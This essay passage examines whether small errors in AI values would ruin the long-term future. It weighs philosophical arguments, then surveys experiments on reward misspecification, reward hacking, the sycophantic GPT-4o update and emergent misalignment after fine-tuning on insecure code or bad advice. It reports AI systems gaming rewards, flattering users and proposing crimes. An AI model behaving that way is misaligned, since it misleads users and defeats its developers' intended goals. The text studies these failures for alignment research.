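
Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of a future to a person's well-being. Someone with good health, money and friends but chronic pain may have a life closer to a typical one than to the best one. One problem can make a life much worse, but most people would still say this life is worth living. Similarly, a factor in the model can come very close to zero but never reaches it.

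A future could lose most of the best possible value and still have some. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren. It could be far better than the present world, and all its joy and discovery would be real. Forethought's argument doesn't support a claim as strong as the one in *Value is Fragile*, which describes a future that becomes "null".

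A critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls it "a major mistake" to keep every factor between zero and one, because futures can easily be worse than nothing. Bad things probably have to be subtracted separately, since if factors could be negative, two terrible ones would multiply to a positive value. This matters for deletions because an agent that stopped caring about suffering might build a future worse than an empty universe. Losing an essential good wouldn't cause that by itself.

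According to the same review, Forethought understates its own conclusion, because with hundreds of factors the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the model, the average falls to 10⁻²⁰ of the theoretical maximum with about 66 factors, but the value of the best feasible future falls too. With 100 factors, a typical future still has only about 10⁻¹⁴ of the best feasible value. This assumes that there really are 100 independent factors and that each counts at full strength.

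### Which moral views escape

Forethought also concludes that very few moral views are "easygoing", meaning that they count a wide range of futures as mostly great.

On *linear* views, twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of the possible value. How resources are used also matters, because the best uses are probably much better than nearly all others. The essay quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. If experiences differ that much in value, filling the galaxies with merely pleasant ones would waste most of the opportunity.

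*Bounded* views put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over so small a range, the curve is nearly a straight line, so the view behaves like a linear one and is hardly more forgiving.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star would reach half of that ceiling. If the view scores good and bad things separately, with equal limits on each, then one star system's worth of bad things would cancel half of the maximum value. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² went badly.

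The exception is a view that subtracts the bad from the good and then caps the result at a low level. On this view, a future can have many flaws and still be mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find the view implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of horrors exactly cancelled the good in many other galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

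A moral view can be fussy without having many essential components. Someone who wants to maximise total pleasure is extremely fussy about how people use each galaxy, but would think nothing of value was lost if the agent in charge lacked boredom or didn't care about reality. So even if most moral views are fussy, as the essay argues, it doesn't follow that most deletions are ruinous.

### Would other people's futures be worthless to you?

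Carlsmith challenges the view that small differences in values are ruinous by applying it to differences between humans. If a slightly wrong value function ruins the future under extreme optimisation, and people's values differ slightly even after reflection, then a future optimised for one person's values should be nearly worthless to most others. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in an experience machine. By this reasoning, if they still held those views on reflection, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky.

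Taken far enough, the argument would rule out your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and he thinks many people would create something far better than paperclips. He wants to show where the assumptions lead if nothing limits them.

His friends' views are deletions, or close to it, so their futures might seem terrible to people who consider novelty or reality essential. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives a similar example. A utilitarian and a Christian might both fight poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each might see the other's future as a radical loss. These differences are also too large to test whether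 slight changes in weight are catastrophic.

In the survey of philosophers, 13 percent would enter the experience machine and 77 percent would not. The 13 percent would not necessarily ruin the future for the rest, because choosing the machine for yourself doesn't mean imposing it on everyone. A person who would plug in may also care that others get the lives they want, and that concern could preserve contact with reality for anyone who values it.

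### The ways out and what they cost

People might converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, while AI Impacts notes that nobody has ruled it out. Nozick gives one reason to hope for it. He thinks contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and if he is right, Carlsmith's friends are making a mistake they could discover.

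If people can reach the right values from different starting points, a defender of the fragility claim has to explain why an AI with nearly human values couldn't. The defender might answer that someone who rejects boredom in theory still gets bored, and so has something to reflect on, unlike a mind with no boredom at all. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the claim about complete deletions, because an AI whose boredom was slightly weaker than a human's would also have something to reflect on.

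Some values may also *saturate*, meaning that beyond a certain point, more resources barely help satisfy them. If one galaxy were enough to meet all your selfish desires, you could devote the other 20 billion to everyone else. But Carlsmith asks why developers couldn't make an AI's values saturate as well. If they could, its odd desires might use up only a small part of the universe, and an error in them would no longer ruin the rest. Saturation doesn't help if an unlimited desire for the wrong thing remains, such as a desire to turn every spare galaxy into happiness machines.

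People might also avoid ruining one another's futures because nobody has enough power to do it. Carlsmith points out that society has never relied on everyone having identical values, and that checks and balances keep us from finding out what our neighbours would do with absolute power. A reader of his essay added that population growth fills the world with people who don't share your values, but you would probably not be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

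This explanation makes fragility a problem of concentrated power as much as of wrong values. People with linear views can take little comfort from it. Suppose 100 groups divide the reachable universe equally, and each considers the others' shares worthless. Each group gets 200 million galaxies, which would be ample on an easygoing view but is only 1 percent of the maximum on a linear one. Carlsmith also warns that a balance among powerful AIs protects people only if somebody who cares about them holds a meaningful share of the power.

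## Which kinds of error trained systems show

Even if human values have only a few essential components, an AI could lose one of them in training. How likely that is depends on the errors training tends to produce. A trained system might lack something people care about, give it the wrong weight, or pursue something else under the same name. Researchers have found examples of all three in experiments since 2022. They have also seen many values change together, a possibility missing from the thought experiments about boredom and consciousness.

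### Nine wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic comparison of wrong rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes), then scored the agents on the correct rewards.

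The wrong rewards fall into three types. A *misweighting* includes everything the designers want but changes the relative importance of those things. An *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. A *scope* error measures something in only part of the world, such as on highways but not on local streets. As the agents' neural networks grew, true reward fell sharply for one of the four misweightings, two of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. It fell more gradually for one other ontological error.

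One of the errors classed as ontological, a pandemic policy that ignores political cost, is a deletion. Another is an added penalty for shooting in the Atari game. The next table re-sorts the nine rewards accordingly and counts the scope error as a definition error.

| Kind of error | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
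| Definition error | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Added component | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one definition error, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small agents learned to merge their cars smoothly onto a highway, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

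The pandemic agent whose reward left out politics did well on all the remaining objectives. Larger versions imposed restrictions before infections were visible, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but might have caused public unrest. Such unrest would be a loss, though a much milder one than those described in *Value is Fragile*.

In the diabetes simulation, the agent minimised medical risk for a patient who wanted to minimise cost. An emergency visit costs about $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger agent's treatment was safer but cost more overall.

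Weight changes caused harm less often than the deletion and the definition errors, but they weren't always safe. In the Atari game, an agent whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement did no worse with a larger network, but longer training eventually lowered its true reward. Nine examples are too few to establish how often each kind of error causes harm. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' abilities but kept each wrong reward fixed, so the results don't show how the loss grows with the size of a weight error.

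In most cases the wrong reward had a strong positive correlation with the right one, even when pursuing the wrong one did harm. The researchers also tested detectors that flag bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. In two tasks where the reward's weights were changed, one detector picked out the worse of two agents 81 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its score was only 53 percent when speed replaced commuting time and 45 percent when the agent ignored politics. A different detector reached 88 percent on the politics task, so no kind of error was hard for every detector to spot.

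### Rewards learned from people

Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand. Developers of language models often train a *reward model* instead. This network learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed model stood in for the human judges, so researchers could measure the true score exactly. As training moved the language model away from its original behaviour, the true score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the distance, then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the same pattern appears across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the model has completed one pass through its training data.

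A rise followed by a fall doesn't show which kind of error is present, because a reward that leaves something out, as in the omission theorem, and heavy-tailed errors can both produce that pattern. Individual cases are more informative. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

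*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more damaging case, in which training lowered a legal-reasoning model's accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions. Training made 141 right answers wrong and corrected only 4 wrong ones. The answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50 to 33 percent. Sounding like a lawyer apparently counted as evidence of good legal reasoning in the reward, which is a definition error.

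### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the models behave. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

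Adding a reward reduces the others' share of the total even if their weights stay the same. For example, if the existing rewards have a total weight of 1 and developers add another with a weight of 0.25, the existing ones fall from 100 to 80 percent of the total. OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights, so we can't tell whether its change was small or large. The change also went beyond weights, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to good ones, and the new signal therefore partly rewarded agreement instead of quality.

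OpenAI called the new version "noticeably" more sycophantic but gave no figure for the size of the effect. Its launch process had no test for flattery. The results of its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This supports Grace's point that the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct mistakes, though the model had no means of resisting the correction.

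### When many values change together

*Emergent misalignment* is a broad change in behaviour that results from *fine-tuning*, or further training, on a narrow task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes, and the models also began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't show this change.

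In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
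| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

After the training, none of the four showed a detectable loss of general knowledge, but their moral judgements had become cruder. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in the role of various characters, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent. Training on secure code also raised the share, but only to 48 percent.

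In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, money and other subjects, and got results similar to those from training on bad code. When trained on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. For health advice, the effect appeared when a quarter of the training answers were wrong.

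Training a model to produce bad code affects its honesty, respect for the law and concern for people's safety all at once, so it doesn't delete just one component. It doesn't look like a set of independent changes to the weights of separate values either. Wang and colleagues looked for *features*, patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly was a "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Playing a bad character makes it easier to produce bad code, but the model also takes on the character's other habits.

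*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of coordinated change in four other models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and breaking rules, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an otherwise well-behaved model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening single features in misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1 percent in the best cases.

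But the changes aren't uniform. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a misaligned model's harmlessness score could range from 73 on one question to 99 on another. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

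If errors in several components tend to occur together, treating each loss as independent will overstate the chance of losing an essential component. Failures would be rarer but worse. They might also be easier to notice, since a chatbot that recommends robbing banks is more conspicuous than one that gives slightly too little weight to novelty.

The old values also seem to survive. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Good health advice worked nearly as well, which would be surprising if the training on insecure code had erased the model's values. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such retraining can leave some misalignment behind. After training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, a misaligned GPT-4o passed the standard tests but still misbehaved on two of the eight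 questions when its instructions resembled those for a coding task.

### Turning one trait up, down or off

Researchers can also change a model's traits without retraining it. *Persona vectors*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, start from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. Researchers collect a model's internal activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't, and average each group. The difference between the averages is a direction, *v*. They can then add a multiple of *v* to the model's activity *h* while it writes:

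h′ = h + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, so small values of α resemble weight changes. To get something like a deletion, you could subtract the part of *h* that lies along *v*, so that the model can no longer use that direction. The trait might still survive if the network also represents it another way.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, came closer to adjusting the weights of values. They looked for directions that govern conflicts between pairs of values such as helpfulness and honesty. In one model, pushing along these directions shifted the trade-off as intended for all eight pairs they tested.

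A deletion, as defined here, leaves the other components unchanged, which may be hard to achieve in a real network. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models played 275 roles, and each model's internal activity was averaged for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. When the analysis was repeated with 240 traits, a few directions again explained much of the variation. The main one ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. A developer who pushes a model away from one of these traits may therefore change several others.

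Traits like these aren't quite values, because a model can sound calm without caring whether anyone is calm. But the results are evidence against thinking of a trained mind as a list from which one item can be removed without affecting the others.

### How models rank values

If a model has a component of human values but gives it the wrong weight, the error should show when that component conflicts with something else. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The largest models chose quite consistently, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 percent of the time.

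The same method gave exchange rates between lives in different countries. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Both had some value, so this is a weight error and not a deletion, but the error is far larger than 10 percent. The model might deny this preference if asked directly.

A tenfold exchange rate between lives in two countries doesn't necessarily lead to a tenfold difference in treatment. The researchers fitted the value of N lives in each country with a curve of the form *a* ln N + *b*, so one more life adds about *a*/N, whatever *b* is. If the curves for two countries differed only in *b*, an agent that maximised their sum would save equal numbers of people in both, provided each life cost the same to save.

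In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,440 dilemmas and measured how strongly each answer favoured each of ten values. One of these was "stimulation", defined as excitement, novelty and challenge in life, which ranked eighth for GPT-5.2 and fifth for Qwen3-Max. So these models do express a preference for novelty, though not a strong one. Learning from human examples seems to preserve values that someone listing human values might forget, just as it preserves noses in computer-generated faces.

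But the rankings moved easily. When the researchers demanded an immediate choice with high stakes, nine of the ten models gave less weight to novelty and all ten gave more weight to security. The researchers also tested two models with an explicit instruction to put one value above everything else, and that value always came first, even if it had previously been last. A single set of weights can't describe a system like this, because the weights depend on the situation.

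Models from different companies also favour different values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflicted. In over 220,000 cases, at least two models disagreed significantly. Anthropic's Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini tended to favour emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI tended to favour efficiency. A good assistant should have nearly all the values tested, so most of these disagreements are about how much weight each value should get.

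Forced choices can make such preferences look firmer than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that two options were equally good or that it depended. When asked directly for their preferences, they gave one of these answers 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy across seven models, but also reported a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that models have structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them.

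### What these systems are not doing

These experiments are better evidence about which errors arise than about what those errors would lead to under extreme optimisation, because none of the systems was choosing the whole future. A flattering chatbot can seriously harm a vulnerable user, but it can't reshape the world to maximise flattery. An agent that mistakenly valued apologies, and searched every possible future for the one with the most of them, could be ruinous even though the same error is only a nuisance in a chatbot.

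These examples also don't show how often each error would arise by accident. Pan and colleagues chose their wrong rewards deliberately, and most studies of emergent misalignment start from training data that researchers made harmful on purpose. The GPT-4o update and the reward model that scored apologies highly are more realistic, because nobody intended the result, but they are individual cases.

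Deletions may be rare in these results partly because they are hard to detect. A language model was trained on many conversations in which people complain of boredom or worry about suffering, so it can discuss those values whether or not they would guide its choices if it had more power. Researchers can also find a missing component only if they think to test for it. Nearly every dilemma they write involves conscious people, so the answers provide little evidence about whether a model would avoid a world without any.

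Systems that behave well today may also stop doing so as they become more capable. In four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent began to exploit an unchanged reward once it was capable enough. True reward dropped suddenly, and they warned that extrapolating from earlier trends would not have predicted the drop.
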